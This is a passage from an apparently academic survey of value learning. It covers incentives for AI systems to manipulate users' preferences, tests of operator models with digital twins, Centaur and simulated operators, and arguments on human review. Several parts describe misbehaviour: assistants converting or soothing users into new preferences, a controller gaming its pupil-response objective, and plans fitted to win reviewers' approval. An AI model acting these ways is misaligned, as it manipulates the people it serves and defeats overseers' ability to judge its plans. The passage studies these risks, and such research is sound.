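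Most people would side with the original Bob, but the mathematics doesn't justify that choice, because the same numbers could describe a man who dreads his first swimming lesson and then loves to swim. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of the situation is sometimes not enough to identify the right standard. A designer also has to judge which influence is legitimate.

Judging by the operator's initial preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate it if he became one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step is then worth −10 by his new preferences. So a system that judges by initial preferences may still have an incentive to change them.

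Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

| What the system maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences of that moment | Converts Bob |
| Satisfaction with everything, by the final preferences | Rewards any influence that leaves the person content at the end |
| Satisfaction by the initial preferences | Locks them in, or pushes Derek into poetry |
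| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Can't help the person improve on that course, and still pushes Derek |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering the course of the preferences | Often allows only inaction |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still push the person away from it |
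| A result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana wants the hard goal, which is worth 4 a day to achieve, but would get 10 a day from the easy goal if she wanted that instead. Getting her to switch gains 6 a day, judged by the preferences she holds at each moment. Even if the switch initially loses 1,000, the gains exceed the loss after 167 days, so a longer horizon makes influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases with two reward functions. A short horizon removes the incentive for such slow influence, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms, such as the reader's loss of trust after clicking on clickbait.

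The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy qualifies if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function, and if no other policy that meets this condition scores higher under one function and at least as high under the rest. Persuading Ana, when her preference for the hard goal is known, narrowly fails this test because it scores −1 under the reward function for the hard goal, while inaction scores 0. If persuasion carried no penalty, it would score 0 under that function and 10 under the other, and it would qualify. The test keeps Ana from ending up worse off than she would be without an assistant, but it doesn't ensure that the assistant does what she asked.

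In other cases the test is too strict, because a plan fails if even one reachable version of the person objects to it, and for Bob only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its designers should consider whether to build it at all. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which version's preferences count when someone changes.

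### Limits on how a person may change

Carroll and colleagues note that their reward functions can't directly rate the move from one set of preferences to another. Ana may have views about that too. She might welcome a change of mind that follows from a good argument and resent one that follows from flattery. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make such views, which they call meta-preferences, into constraints on the system. They argue that preferences come in layers, from momentary wants to lasting values, that all the layers change, and that people construct them partly through interaction, including interaction with AI. The system should estimate what is good for the person over a whole course of events and pursue it within five limits:

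- Conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below a set level.
- At the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

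The first two limits would accept some changes that many people would call manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant that soothes her worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt has reduced her inner conflict, and the final Alice is satisfied. The fourth limit may not stop it either, since accurate claims can persuade. Much therefore depends on the third, which Kanwal and Tran call bounded influence. They define the system's influence at time t as

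Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ] under the system's policy, E[θₜ] under the baseline ),

where d is a distance between preference states. Each Δ(t) must stay below δ, and their sum over time must stay below a budget B.

Let θ be how strongly Ana leans towards the easy goal, from 0 to 1, and suppose it would stay at 0.5 under the baseline. Persuading her completely would move θ to 1, making Δ = 0.5, which a limit of δ = 0.1 rules out. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast she changes, but Δ measures the distance from the baseline, not from the previous step, so the formula limits how far she can ever move. The budget has a similar effect. If a good teacher shifted Ana's leaning by 0.1 for life, the shift would use up another 0.1 of the budget at every step, and any fixed budget would eventually run out.

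The formula also compares only averages. A policy that makes Ana a fanatic for the easy goal with probability one half, and a fanatic for the hard goal otherwise, has an average θ of 0.5, so its measured influence is zero. The random answer passed as unriggable for the same reason. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the averages would help to fix this.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to separate the layers, which distances to use, where to set the limits and which baseline to choose. A baseline of minimal intervention suits a system that might manipulate people, but they suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because preserving the person's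 agency may then require intervention. Choosing a baseline therefore requires the same judgement about legitimate influence as Bob's case.

The designers would also have to measure Ana's preferences to know whether the system was within its limits. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, and conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. A weekly check on whether the system had changed Ana's preferences might therefore change them slightly each time.

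## Testing an operator model

The designers have no list of Ana's true preferences to compare with the utility function that the extraction rule E returns, so they can only check that function indirectly. They can test whether the operator model predicts choices it was not fitted to. They can run the whole procedure on a simulated operator whose preferences they wrote themselves, and see whether it recovers those preferences. They can change the circumstances of a choice so that rival explanations of Ana's behaviour lead to different predictions. They can also refine the world model M and check whether the extracted preferences stay the same.

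### Predicting choices the model has not seen

Prediction is the easiest of these to test. The largest recent tests use "digital twins", language models given a record of a particular person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each adult talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in surveys, and played economic games for real money.

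Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey. A later revision of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several sources of information using questions from the General Social Survey. The last column below divides each score by 79.5 per cent, the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers.

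| Source of the predicted answer | Correct | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% | 91% |

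Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent, so a score of 92 is less impressive than it sounds. The decision trees do about as well as the best simulation, though they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. They are just sequences of splits on survey data, and nobody would expect to find a person's preferences in them.

The economic games are closer to what E needs, because people had money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, those based on demographics by 0.27, and predictions that used the group average for everyone by 0.28. People who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. A two-hour interview about someone's life therefore helped to predict what she would say about politics or religion, but not what she would do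 with money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour under different incentives.

A harder test used the participants of *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. Its first twins achieved 88 per cent of people's own consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each answer as

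accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale,

so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The average was 0.748. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The full record did help the twins to rank people. Across participants, the average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins based on demographics alone. To show how ranking can improve when accuracy does not, Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the demographic twins both answer 3 and the full twins answer 3 and 5, every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins are in the right order. Correct ordering is useful to a market researcher, but an assistant that serves only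 Ana gains little from knowing that she is more patient than her neighbour if it is wrong about how patient she is.

The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the model given no information about the people (an average distance of 0.175) than to those of the people themselves (0.252). Park and colleagues used richer records and found the opposite. Their simulations with the interview and surveys agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent. The two studies used different models, records and questions, so we can't attribute the difference to any one of these. On personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that many models' scores stay close to the human average, and concludes that a low average error isn't evidence of individualised behaviour.

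A model of a typical person could do quite well on a test of predicting Ana's behaviour, and E would then return a typical person's preferences instead of hers. The designers should therefore compare the operator model with one built without information about Ana, and look at the cases where their predictions differ. Even perfect prediction would not determine her preferences, because any reward function, paired with a suitable planner, can produce the same behaviour.

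### Centaur and what it predicts

Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, is an ambitious attempt to predict human choices with a single model. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on over 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, it predicted behaviour better than all the specialised models built for individual tasks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that this kind of training improved predictions for new participants and new experiments.

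Centaur may not be a good starting point for a model of one person. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on it did worse than the ones built on GPT-4.1. The cause could be Centaur's older Llama base model, the format of the questions, or differences between the new studies and Centaur's training data.

Pirolli argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related criticism using the two-step task, in which people choose between options whose chances of reward change over time. Psychologists designed the task to study how people reach their choices, so it can't be scored by counting correct answers. Centaur scored an average of 0.51 nats on it, which means that it typically gave a probability of about 60 per cent to the choice a person made. When Centaur did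 the task itself, it also reproduced the split between people who plan with a model of the task and people who repeat whatever was rewarded. *LAPITHS* proposes dividing a model's score for resembling people in output by its score for resembling them in structure. A high ratio means that the model acts like a person but doesn't meet the limits that theories of human learning impose.

This criticism matters little to someone who only wants forecasts, but it is more serious for E, which has to separate what Ana wants from her beliefs and mistakes.

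### Recovering preferences that the designers planted

Designers can test a learner on a simulated operator because they programmed its true preferences and can check the learner's answer against them. If they program a simulated Ana to value a reward at 10 but halve that value when the reward is delayed, they know the learner should return 10, not 5. Earlier studies, including the 2019 attempt to learn people's biases from data, used this test to measure how much error a wrong decision model causes.

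*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) applied the test to a network that was not trained to model people. An AI agent in a small grid world earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking them back. The agent can scare the human away with an electric fence, but the fence reduces the agent's reward while it is on, so the agent does best by turning it on just before the human becomes angry.

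Wichers then trained a small classifier on 50 labelled examples to predict from the agent's internal activations whether the human was content. The measure of success is AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random case in which the human is content than to a random one in which the human isn't, so random guessing would get 0.5.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
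| All activations in the agent's last hidden layer | 0.93 |
| The single best activation | 0.88 |
| The image of the grid world | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |

One internal variable contained much of the information about the human's state, and the network had formed it without any labels. This is encouraging for finding Ana's preferences in M. However, the fourth row shows that the agent tracked the human's mood because the mood affected its own reward. When anger did not lower that reward, the agent's activations predicted the mood no better than the image did. A network trained in this way may represent what Ana wants only where her wants affect its reward. The planted preference was also a single fact, content or not, with no false beliefs or biases to separate from it. Wichers proposed using the classifier as a new reward for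 the agent and repeating the process, but left that experiment for later.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) works with a much larger set of possible goals. Its assistant helps someone build in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals she has. A neural network predicts her actions and the reward, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and in a study with real people it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. This shows that assistance games can work at a scale that earlier methods couldn't handle. But a building is unusually easy to check because anyone can compare it with the plan, and there is no such plan for a goal like Ana's wish for her friend to be safe.

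A planted preference also tests the learner only on the kinds of operator that its designers thought of. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (Falcone, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It simulates a controller for a remotely operated robot arm or a prosthesis. The controller infers how far the device feels like part of the operator's body, and whether she relies more on sight or on her sense of where her limbs are. It then chooses settings to suit her. It infers perceptual states rather than preferences, but as in Ana's case, it has only indirect evidence of a hidden fact about an operator.

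With 300 synthetic operators of five types, the controller's average confidence in the true type rose from 20 per cent to 80 per cent within a minute. The feeling of embodiment reached 1.68 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.73 under the best fixed setting. An operator model may be good enough to act on before it is fully accurate. After 30 seconds, the controller's best guess about the type was wrong for about a quarter of operators, but it had already chosen the right kind of feedback for 89 per cent, because neighbouring types often need the same setting.

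Falcone then changed one property of the operators at a time and left the controller unchanged, except for the corrections listed in the table.

| Operators | Gain over the best fixed setting | Final confidence in the true type |
|---|---|---|
| As the controller assumes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| A gaze signal that the controller trusts carries no information | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| The same, with the controller's model corrected | 0.64 | 0.59 |
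| The operator's type changes after a minute, which the controller thinks impossible | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| The same, but the controller allows for slow drift | 0.93 | 0.68 |

If Falcone had tested only operators who match the controller's assumptions, the controller would have looked nearly perfect. The second and fourth rows are more relevant to Ana, whose answers may be less informative than the system assumes and whose preferences change. The controller still got 84 per cent of the possible gain when the operators fell on a continuous scale instead of into five types, so a roughly correct assumption can be good enough.

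One alternative controller in the study had the sole aim of keeping the operator's pupil responses small, as a sign that the device wasn't surprising them. It spent 19 per cent of the session with the feedback at its lowest level, and the operators' success rate fell from 90 to 74 per cent. This is a simple example of a system improving its score by weakening the evidence, and Falcone expected it from the way the simulation works.

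The designers have to go back to the real Ana to find out whether she resembles any of the simulated operators, no matter how many there are.

### Changing the circumstances of a choice

Ana's choices between a reward worth 6 now and a later reward could mean that the later reward is worth 5 to her, or that it is worth 10 and she halves it because of the delay. Changing the delays can help distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the probability that she takes the reward whose value is in doubt, with β = 1.

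| Choice | Worth 5, no bias | Worth 10, halves delayed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 now or the other reward later | 27% | 27% |
| Both now | 27% | 98% |
| Both later | 27% | 88% |

When both rewards are immediate, the two readings predict such different choices that a few are enough to tell them apart. Taking the doubtful reward five times in a row shifts the odds by a factor of about 650 in favour of the second reading, while a single refusal shifts them by a factor of about 40 the other way.

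If β is unknown, the learner also needs the third row. Suppose Ana is more reliable, with β = 2, values the reward at 8 and counts it at 69 per cent of that when it is delayed. She would still take it 27 per cent of the time in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, but with both rewards delayed she would take it 94 per cent of the time instead of 88. That difference shows up after a few hundred choices.

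The designers have to offer these choices to the real Ana rather than rely on M's prediction of what she would choose, because M's prediction about the new circumstances is one of the things in doubt. They also have to be able to change the delay without changing the reward. This is easy with money but not with something like a holiday, because a trip that starts in ten minutes is a different reward from a trip in June.

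Suppose the operator takes the reward 98 per cent of the time when both options are immediate. The designers then know that the reward is worth 10 to her now and that delay halves the weight she gives it. They still need a normative assumption to decide whether the halving is a mistake, because the predicted choices in every row are the same either way.

Changed circumstances can also expose a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states one such worry about Centaur precisely. Write I for the instructions of an experiment, S for the options it presents, F for the feedback after each choice and C₁, …, Cₜ for a person's choices so far. The strongest version of the worry is that

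P(Cₜ₊₁ | I, S, F, C₁, …, Cₜ) = P(Cₜ₊₁ | C₁, …, Cₜ).

In that case, a model could predict the next choice just as well without reading anything about the task. In a weaker version, the model uses the recurring layout of the text to find the person's past choices and ignores the description of the options. Such a model would learn that Ana takes the doubtful reward 27 per cent of the time and would keep predicting that figure after the delay had gone. *Small Foundation Models* says that existing studies partly test the strong version and do not test the weaker one, and it proposes a design that separates the kinds of information in the prompt.

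The digital twins have already had mixed results on a test of this kind. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. The twins also failed to reproduce two other well-known irregularities in how people compare options, and tended to give the more rational answer. If the designers tested an operator model only with textbook experiments, they might conclude that it predicts Ana's choices when it is only reproducing published findings.

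Park and colleagues ran their simulations through five published experiments in which groups of people faced different circumstances. In the simulations based on interviews and surveys, the effects fell in much the same order of size as among participants, with a correlation of 0.92, but were exaggerated by a median factor of 4.9. In one experiment, people showed almost no effect, but the demographic simulations produced a significant effect in one direction and those based only on surveys produced one in the opposite direction. Five experiments are too few to say how often this happens. The experiments also measure how a group responds to a change, while a system that serves Ana needs to predict how she responds.

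*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to testing a model of individuals. It evaluates a fixed method on 30 people and 20 products, all new to the method. It claims success only on this pricing task, not on other kinds of question. A new product is a fairly small change in circumstances, and a value-learning system would cause much larger ones.

### Refining the world model

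To test whether the preferences stay the same when M changes, the designers could train several world models, each more detailed than the last, on the same recordings of Ana. They would run E on every version, use each resulting utility function to rank the same few hundred pairs of outcomes, and count how many pairs change order. For comparison, they would also retrain a model of the same size from a different random start. If refinement reverses 12 per cent of the pairs and plain retraining reverses 11, the added detail has done little harm, but the method is unstable even without it.

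The test would catch the fault in de Blanc's method that made the value of the friend's capture depend on how many actions the system had.

Stability isn't enough, though. A learner that wrongly assumes Ana has no bias may return 5 for the later reward at every level of detail. A reporter that only simulates what she would believe will keep reporting that her friend is safe, however much M improves. Some changes are also legitimate, as when a more accurate model shows that an outcome she hoped for can't happen, or that what she treated as one outcome is actually two. The designers would need to ask her about a sample of the reversed pairs, and could explain the relevant difference first.

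None of the experiments with Wichers's agent, the digital twins, Centaur, AssistanceZero or Falcone's controller tests this. The nearest case is de Blanc's corridor, which went from four cells to five. Peng and colleagues rebuilt their twins on several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all performed modestly at best. But they compared the twins' answers with people's, and two models can be equally accurate overall while attributing different preferences to the same person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* observes that existing benchmarks mainly measure how well a twin predicts new responses or reproduces patterns of behaviour. The fitted twins and their data already exist, so measuring how closely the implied preferences agree across language models would not require new participants.

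### Asking people to judge the result

The designers might prefer to show Ana what the system plans to do and ask whether she approves. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that this check is weaker when the system contains a model of people. In their example, an AI designs a city's mass transit system, and its plans look good to reviewers. If the AI knows a lot about transport but nothing about the reviewers, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has a model of what reviewers approve of, the plan may look good because the AI has fitted it to their approval.

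Suppose half of all the plans a system might propose are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones, an approved plan is good with probability

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the system can make its bad plans as persuasive as its good ones, reviewers approve 90 per cent of both. The probability that an approved plan is good then falls to 0.5, and approval no longer helps to tell good plans from bad ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the exam a worse measure of what a student knows.

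Leaving out the model of people only partly removes the problem. If the designers reject every version of the system whose plans look bad and keep adjusting it until one looks good, they may select for plans that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that optimises directly against a model of its reviewers. They add that human models make some software bugs more dangerous. A system that mistakenly maximises the reverse of its objective does less harm if the objective was solving puzzles than if it was an accurate description of what people want.

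Kumar and Garrabrant also describe a drawback of avoiding human models, which is that useful tasks in complex settings become harder to specify. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system, involve people anyway, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them. One reply to their argument is that human feedback on a system's reasoning, as well as its results, could make it much safer, and the system would learn about people from that feedback. Another is that how much a system learns about people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. On that view, a physics system could learn from human supervisors and still know little psychology, while a marketing system would know a lot however its designers trained it. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They think designers should decide early whether to model humans, since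 it is worth doing very well or not at all.

Soares's design requires a detailed model of Ana, because the system can't serve her without one. The system can use that model to predict which descriptions of its plans she will like, so her approval is weak evidence that it has learned her preferences. Tests with planted preferences avoid this weakness because the designers write down the right answer before the learner runs. Tests that predict Ana's choices can avoid it too, if the designers use records from before the system was switched on and never give it access to them. The system can't have influenced those choices or fitted its model to them.
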